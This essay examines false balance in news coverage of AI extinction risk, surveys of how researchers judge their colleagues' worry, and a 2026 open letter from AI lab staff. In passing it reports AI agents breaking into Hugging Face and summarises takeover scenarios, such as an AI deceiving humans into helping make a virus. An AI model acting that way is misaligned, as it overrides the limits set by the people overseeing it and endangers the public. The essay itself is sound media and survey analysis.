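| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

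The last column comes from squaring the three shares and adding them. For the carbon tax, 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² is about 0.87.

Every participant saw the percentages. About half also read a short comment from an economist on each side, and Koehler told them that he had picked one from each camp. On the first two statements, the people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. On the last two statements, where the economists were divided, the comments had little effect.

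Koehler suggests several explanations. People may take two opposing quotations to represent two equal camps, or the conflict may make them feel less certain. They may also fail to allow for how the quotations were chosen. In an older experiment he describes, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalised from him to prison guards as a whole, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. A newspaper reader may likewise know that a reporter went looking for a dissenter and still take the dissenter as typical.

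Three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp (2021) had more hopeful results. Reading a contrarian's arguments lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the contrarian had no relevant expertise or the arguments appeared alongside the consensus view. But people who then read a statement about where most experts stand showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

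The two results are compatible, because Koehler found that adding quotations to a tally did some harm, while Imundo and Rapp found that adding a statement to a balanced story helped. An editor who quotes a dissenter should therefore include the statement, but shouldn't expect it to always cancel the quotation's effect.

Some ways of showing the weight of evidence seem to work better than others. Koehler describes a study by Dixon and colleagues in which figures on expert agreement about vaccines did more to offset false balance when shown with a photograph of scientists from the majority. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two methods for broadcast debates about vaccination. Warning the audience about false balance beforehand reduced the science denier's influence, but inviting more defenders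 of the science than deniers did not.

### What balance requires when experts are split

Researchers seem divided on AI extinction risk, more like Koehler's economists on the minimum wage than his economists on the carbon tax. Quoting both sides therefore doesn't hide a consensus, but it can still misrepresent the disagreement.

In another of Koehler's experiments, everyone saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films. Some people also read the most positive and most negative review of each film, while others read two typical reviews. People who saw only the counts rated the critics' overall agreement at 3.6 on average. The average was 2.5 among those who read the extreme reviews and 4.5 among those who read the typical ones. Extreme reviews therefore made the critics seem more divided than the counts alone did, while typical reviews made them seem more united.

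Television producers tend to choose the extremes. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. If a producer picked two respondents at random, the chance of getting one from each of these groups would be

2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 12.5%.

A debate between Soares and LeCun therefore shows a disagreement that would occur in at most about one in eight random pairs of respondents, and in fewer if one of the pair had to be as pessimistic as Soares, who considers extinction the most likely outcome. Viewers of such a debate would not hear from the half of respondents who fall between the two groups.

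Whether equal time for each side is fair also depends on the claim. The first three figures below come from the same survey, and the last row uses the conclusion of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

| Claim under debate | Expert support | Effect of giving each side equal time |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is at least 10% | 51% | Roughly matches the respondents |
| The chance is at least 25% | 26% | Makes this view look about twice as common as it is |
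| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 72% | Makes this view look less common than it is |
| Current systems cannot take control of humanity | The report's conclusion | Makes a finding look like an open question |

Because of non-response bias, even an equal split on the first claim could exaggerate how common alarm is.

The same two guests can easily cover all four claims in ten minutes. If the presenter introduces the discussion as "Will AI kill us all?", viewers can't tell that the guests are evenly matched on one claim and badly mismatched on another. Equal time is easiest to defend when the guests are arguing about a ban or a licensing law, because the answer depends partly on values, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

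### Two complaints about AI coverage

People who worry about extinction complain that reporters treat a common concern as a fringe belief, while sceptics complain that they treat speculation as established and leave out those who doubt it. Both complaints have some support, though the evidence is thin. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied public discussion of AI on a large scale.

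Existential risk makes up a fairly small part of AI news in the studies that have measured it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks ranked fifth of six risk categories in news coverage across 27 countries, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted 74 Swedish newspaper articles on AI by subject and put nine under "Risk", compared with 16 on ethics and 10 on regulation. A blogger at the University of Nottingham found only about 200 articles on AI and existential risk in British newspapers from 2007 to 2023, or roughly one a month.

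This gives the worried side a reasonable case, but a newspaper can cover extinction risk rarely without dismissing it. Most AI researchers worry more about other things, as their answers on deepfakes and manipulation show, so a newspaper that gives extinction a small share of its AI coverage may be reflecting their priorities fairly well.

Sceptics can point to the tone of AI coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, coverage moved towards "a more cautious and even alarmist stance". Freethink's opinion piece *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian stories have far outnumbered utopian ones. It quotes Nick Diakopoulos, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, who calls the result the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding.

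Other researchers describe less extreme coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more criticism and uncertainty than people had assumed, along with a recurring idea that AI's advance is inevitable. Readers who absorb that idea may see both a pause and a slow, manageable transition as unrealistic, which would be unfair to campaigners and to sceptics like Narayanan.

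Both sides could also object to how much reporters rely on the industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* argues that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage, and that reporters often repeat their claims without much scrutiny. This habit used to produce mostly optimistic stories about products. In September 2026 it produced alarming ones, because the industry figures who made news were warning of disaster. In either case, academics and other outsiders get less space.

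The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't consistently distract readers from AI's present harms. Crowding out sceptical experts is a separate problem, though, and people who read those headlines might still not have learned that many researchers consider catastrophe very unlikely.

None of these studies appears to have counted how often reporters pair an alarmed expert with a doubtful one, or how often they say which view is more common. A content analyst could count both with a method like Boykoff and Boykoff's, but would need a different standard of balance for each claim. For example, giving both sides equal space may be accurate for a claim about a 10% risk of extinction but misleading for a claim about what present systems can do.

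### Four stories from September 2026

Four stories published after Coxon resigned from Anthropic show how differently reporters can present the same dispute. They are an L.A. Times story, a short Semafor item by Chivers, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, and Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The row for Semafor covers the headline and opening lines, which are all that many readers see of any story.

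| Story | Alarmed voices | Doubting voices | Survey of experts | Wording about how common the views are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L.A. Times | Coxon, Hubinger, David Krueger | Unnamed "optimists" and "cynics" | None | "Multiple leading researchers" have warned for years |
| Chivers (opening) | Christiano | None | None | "Top AI pioneers" |
| Scripps News | Soares, Larsen | Khlaaf, Xing, Herbert Lin | None | "Not everyone in the AI community" agrees |
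| Gulf News | Coxon, Amodei, Nick Bostrom | Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, unnamed experts | None | "Some experts", "many AI researchers" |

None of the wording in the last column helps a reader guess whether alarmed experts make up 5% or 95% of the field. The reporters could have cited AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had come out more than two years earlier.

The L.A. Times story comes closest to what sceptics complain about. It names Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and quotes him saying "we need to stop AI now". It attributes the reply to unnamed optimists, who argue that people fixed earlier dangers such as the Y2K computer bug as they emerged, and that an AI would still need humans to build things in the physical world. These are serious arguments, but readers can't look up who makes them or judge whether they know the subject.

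Scripps News names three critics and gives their qualifications, but it also calls the worried side "doomsayers" and "Cassandras". Most readers will probably take both words as mockery, even though Cassandra's prophecies were true. The story ends with Lin, a Stanford scholar, suggesting that programmers expect limitless progress because they find it "seductive" to bring a machine to life. He may be right about their psychology, but that doesn't show that their forecast is wrong.

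The stories are better at disclosing interests. Gulf News quotes Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, as saying that AI companies like frightening scenarios because they help with recruiting. The story also mentions that he sits on an OpenAI council on frontier risks, so readers know he is connected to one of those companies. Scripps News reports that Larsen used to work at the institute Soares runs, which gives readers a reason not to treat them as fully independent witnesses. The L.A. Times mentions the suspicion that large AI companies want regulation because it would hold back new competitors. That suspicion applies more plausibly to a company's chief executive than to Coxon, who had just left his job.

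### Weighing evidence about something that hasn't happened

*A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger, who defined balanced science coverage as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". This is harder for AI extinction risk than for climate change, because there are no measurements to weigh and a count of expert opinions is a weak substitute.

Reporters can do better by breaking the claim into parts, because there is evidence about some of them. Gulf News partly does this by going through scenarios one at a time. On nuclear war, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that safeguards in the command systems prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present". RAND added that this could change if governments build AI into their decisions about nuclear weapons. Readers learn what protects them now and what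 could remove that protection, which is more useful than a "yes" from one expert and a "no" from another.

This method also shows where evidence is weaker than it sounds. Khlaaf told Scripps News that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, and that someone had to carry the Stuxnet worm into Iran's on a USB drive. That isolation is a real obstacle for an AI system, but the worm did get in with human help, and Larsen's scenario for a deadly virus also depends on an AI tricking a human into helping. A reporter who put the two points side by side would give readers the narrower question of how easily an AI could recruit or deceive the people it needs.

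Soares would probably reply that this misses his point. He told Scripps News that his worry is not an AI that takes our nuclear weapons but one that could start from almost nothing and develop its own, or something more advanced. Xing calls this sort of argument "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments legislate. Without deciding who is right, a reporter can say that evidence about today's safeguards can't refute Soares and that he can't offer the evidence Xing wants.

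Tests of current models and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are evidence about the steps in between. A fair story would give them full weight as evidence about present systems, then say that experts disagree about how far they apply to later ones. Beyond that, the reporter has no direct evidence, and the distribution of expert estimates is the best thing left to report.

### A test for editors

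An editor could check a story about extinction risk with five questions before publishing it:

1. Are the quoted experts disagreeing about the same claim?
2. Does the story say how common each view is, and among which group?
3. Does anyone quoted or described hold a view between the extremes?
4. Are the people on each side named, with their relevant expertise and interests?
5. Where there is evidence about part of the claim, does the story include it?

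The Scripps News story does well on the last two. Xing and Khlaaf both discuss subjects close to their training, and the story gives everyone's affiliation. It also describes specific obstacles to each scenario, such as the controls on supplies that make chemical weapons hard to produce even though blueprints are available online.

It does less well on the first question. Khlaaf and Xing mostly discuss whether particular routes to extinction would work, while Soares claims that a superhuman AI would find routes nobody has thought of. Readers could easily think that one side has answered the other. On the third question, the closest to a middle view is Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which appears in the second paragraph among the warnings.

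The story fails the second question, but that failure is the easiest to fix. After the line about "not everyone in the AI community", the reporter could add the median estimates and response rate from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A short interview with a researcher whose estimate is 5% would also help, since Koehler's results suggest that readers may remember Soares and Xing better than they remember the survey.

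## Do AI researchers misjudge how worried their colleagues are?

Reporters often gauge how common a view is by asking a researcher what others in the field think. In the one good test of such guesses about AI catastrophe, the average guess was close to correct. In 2022, language technology researchers guessed on average that 37% of their colleagues considered an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, and 36% of respondents did. That survey was done before ChatGPT, and more recent claims that people in AI companies hide their fears are based on testimony.

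### How a group misreads itself

Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone lying. A new student who holds a beer she doesn't want knows she is doing it to fit in, but when she sees other students holding beers, she assumes they like drinking. They assume the same about her, because people know their own motives but see only other people's behavior.

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented this kind of misjudgement among Princeton undergraduates in 1993. On average, students said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. If they had judged their peers correctly, their average comfort would have matched their average estimate of it. A mistaken belief about a group can also become partly true as members conform to it. Over time the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, though the women's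 did not.

Correcting people's misjudgements of their peers can change their behaviour. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, had some first-year students discuss how their peers misjudge one another and others discuss how to make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

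Americans make a similar mistake about climate change. In a study published in 2022, Gregg Sparkman and two colleagues surveyed 6,119 people. Depending on the question, 66% to 80% supported major climate policies or were worried about the climate, but their average guesses for Americans overall were between 37% and 43%. People who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, which would make a large majority look smaller but wouldn't make it look like a minority, so the respondents probably held a real misconception.

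### What language researchers guessed about one another

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) looked for the same kind of mistake among people who study natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements, then guessed whether the share of the field that would agree was 0–20%, 80–100%, or in one of the three ranges between. The table gives some results from the peer-reviewed version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023).

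| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
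| NLP research will have a good effect on the world overall | 71% | 87% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |

On average, then, respondents neither overestimated nor underestimated worry about catastrophe, but individual guesses across the whole survey were off by about 18 to 21 points. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses were the least accurate.

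Still, the average limits how many people can have made the classic mistake. The team counted each range as its midpoint, so 60–80% counts as 70 and 0–20% as 10. Let *x* be the share of guessers who thought that more than 60% of the field would agree about catastrophe. That share is largest if all of them chose 60–80% and everyone else chose the lowest range, which gives

70*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 37,

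or *x* = 45%. So at least 55% of guessers did not make the mistake of seeing a clear majority where there was a minority.

Respondents judged worry about catastrophe about as well as they judged other views of similar popularity. Six other statements had between 30% and 42% agreement, and the average guess for those was about 38%. This suggests that a tendency to guess closer to 50% didn't hide a real underestimate by raising guesses about a view that only 36% held.

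Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may get too much attention, since respondents underestimated how many colleagues expect NLP to do good. This evidence seems weak, because respondents underestimated support for all five statements that more than 80% of them supported, by 16 to 29 points, and the errors were smallest for the two about NLP's effects on the world. The scaling result is better evidence that a view voiced often can seem more common than it is. Respondents thought nearly half of the field believed in scaling, when about one in six did.

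The survey's 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who had published enough to qualify. Nearly three quarters were academics, 58% lived in the United States, and most followed the field on Twitter. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the true share was below 36% and the guesses were too high.

The 36% figure may understate serious concern, because some respondents objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. "Plausible" is also vague enough to cover anything from a likely event to one that is merely possible. It is unclear whether researchers would guess their colleagues' views as accurately if asked about a specific probability of extinction.

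Views also differed between groups. Among women, 46% thought such a catastrophe plausible, as did 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority. Someone who judges the field by her own friends could easily overestimate or underestimate how worried researchers are.

No survey of AI researchers since then appears to have paired the two questions about catastrophe. Researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views may well have changed more than their own opinions. Public warnings became far more common from 2023, while the AI Impacts surveys show only modest changes in what researchers believe. A researcher who judges by the news could now overestimate how worried the field is.

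### What people say in private

If Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private, the public is misled, but the executives' colleagues may not be. Coxon knew about the fear because people told him. Pluralistic ignorance requires people to hide their views from each other, but Coxon describes people hiding them from journalists.

Coxon is most often quoted as saying that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, but he also described differences between companies. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he says that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well, but that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" them. An OpenAI engineer who took the first quote as a description of her colleagues would overestimate their fear.

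Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If he is right, junior staff's sense of how worried the company's employees are depends on how openly their managers talk. They would underestimate the concern if managers kept their fears to themselves and overestimate it if managers talked about them a lot.

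The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", according to Fortune (2026), because he gave no proof of specific negligence. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That makes his account of what he heard more believable, but it doesn't show that the people who confided in him were typical, since frightened people probably confide in someone who shares their fears.

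Staff have also had legal reasons to stay silent. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to outsiders. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names.

The people Palisade Research interviewed on video work or have worked at the same three companies. Several said on camera what Coxon claimed to hear in private, including Geoffrey Irving, who gave an estimate of about half. They also explained why they stay or left. Neel Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

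According to SMARTmania, Palisade says the sample isn't representative. Palisade relied on its own contacts and heard mostly from people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews. The series shows that some laboratory staff will state alarming views under their own names, which counts somewhat against the idea that everyone is hiding their views. It can't show how many of their colleagues agree, or what those colleagues think the others believe.

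### Doubters can keep quiet too

The economist Timur Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when social pressure leads people to publicly express a view they don't privately hold. He applied the idea to Eastern Europe, where communist governments seemed secure until 1989 partly because citizens concealed how much they disliked them. His theory applies to any view that people think could get them into trouble.

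Researchers may hide their worry at a university, given the ridicule one academic described to Field and colleagues, and their doubt at a company whose leaders encourage talk of an intelligence explosion. An engineer at Anthropic who finds extinction far-fetched would have to say so to people who joined the company because of that risk, and whose chief executive shares their concern. He may keep his doubts to himself, and Coxon and Marks would then hear from his worried colleagues but not from him.

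So AI researchers could be hiding worry about extinction risk in some workplaces and doubt about it in others. The 2022 survey would have missed much of this, because only 22% of its respondents worked in industry.

Researchers can use a *list experiment* to test whether a company's staff hide their views on extinction risk. They would randomly give half the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would get the same four plus "AI is at least 10% likely to kill all humans". If the averages were 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of staff would agree with the added statement, and nobody would have revealed their own answer. If only 25% agreed when asked directly, that would mean some staff hide their worry, whereas 55% would mean some hide their doubts. The method needs large samples because the harmless statements add noise, but the leading companies employ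 thousands of people.

### Ten colleagues who are all worried

Even people who know each other's views may stay silent. Suppose Ana and Ben would each ask their manager to delay a release, but only if the other did too. A friend tells each of them in confidence that the other is worried. Ana still can't be sure that Ben knows she is worried, and if he doesn't, he will keep quiet and she will be asking alone. Ben has the same doubt about Ana. If the friend instead tells them both together, the doubt disappears, although neither learns anything new about the other's view of the release.

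The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in his book *Rational Ritual* that public ceremonies work partly by creating common knowledge, because everyone who attends sees the message and also sees the others seeing it. Publishing a survey can also create some common knowledge. Julian Michael and colleagues point out that NLP researchers already knew AGI was controversial, and that after their survey "we can know that we know".

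In larger groups, small differences in courage can have large effects. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. For example, there could be two teams of ten in which everybody is privately worried about extinction.

| | Thresholds | People who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
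| Team A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Team B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In Team A, the person with a threshold of 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to speak, those two are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have spoken. Team B differs only in that one person needs to hear two colleagues instead of one, so after the person with a threshold of 0 speaks, nobody else does. An outsider would think that Team A was ten times as worried. The lone speaker in Team B might well conclude that the others disagree with her.

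If one person from a neighbouring team also spoke up, the two people in Team B with thresholds of 2 would join in, and then all the others in turn. An organiser could get the same result by privately collecting signatures and promising to publish them only if all ten people signed. Each signatory would then appear beside nine others, which would be enough for even the most cautious. The 2023 statement on extinction was similarly meant to make concern easier to voice.

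But the model applies equally to people who aren't worried. Suppose that the five people in Team A with thresholds of 5 to 9 don't fear extinction and only want to fit in. Once the five worried people have spoken, the others follow one by one, and the team again looks unanimous, even though only five of its ten members are worried.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public letter from AI company staff so far appeared on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier" says AI could greatly improve the future but might not, and that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories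 include Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatures, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous. Of the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger thezvi soon counted 1,224, and Willison gives 1,324. The count could have risen because people waited to see other names before adding their own, or because they heard about the letter late.

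The letter made support for a slowdown public in a way that hundreds of private conversations could not. An employee who had wondered whether asking for a slowdown would make her look disloyal could now read the names of 867 people who had asked for one, and she knew that her manager could read them too. Six weeks later, Coxon, Hubinger and Marks made much starker statements. The threshold model would predict something like this, but three people are too few to confirm it, and the Hugging Face attack had given everyone another reason to speak.

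The companies made signing easier still. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who had kept quiet out of fear could now come forward safely. But that safety also makes a signature weaker evidence of the signer's own views than it would be if signing had been risky. Someone at Anthropic who saw the chief executive's name on the list may have signed because it seemed expected.

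Nearly a quarter of the first signatories of the 2026 letter stayed anonymous even though their employers supported it, compared with almost half in 2024. The drop doesn't show that staff have become less afraid, because the 2024 letter criticised the employers. Anonymous signatures also do less to create common knowledge, since readers can't tell whether they know the people who signed.

The letter's request also doesn't mention a probability of extinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". A person could sign because she expects disaster within five years, because she fears cyberattacks, or because she thinks it is worth having a way to slow down any fast-moving technology.

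The count also doesn't say how many employees share even that modest view. If a company has *N* employees, a share *w* of them agree with a letter, and a share *q* of those who agree sign it, the number of signatures is

*S* = *N* × *w* × *q*.

Suppose that 500 of a company's 5,000 employees sign a letter. This could happen if 10% of staff agree with it and all of them sign, or if 50% agree but only a fifth of those sign because the rest are busy, cautious or on holiday. If some people sign only to fit in, the share who agree could be below 10%. Someone would have to survey the employees who didn't sign to tell these cases apart.
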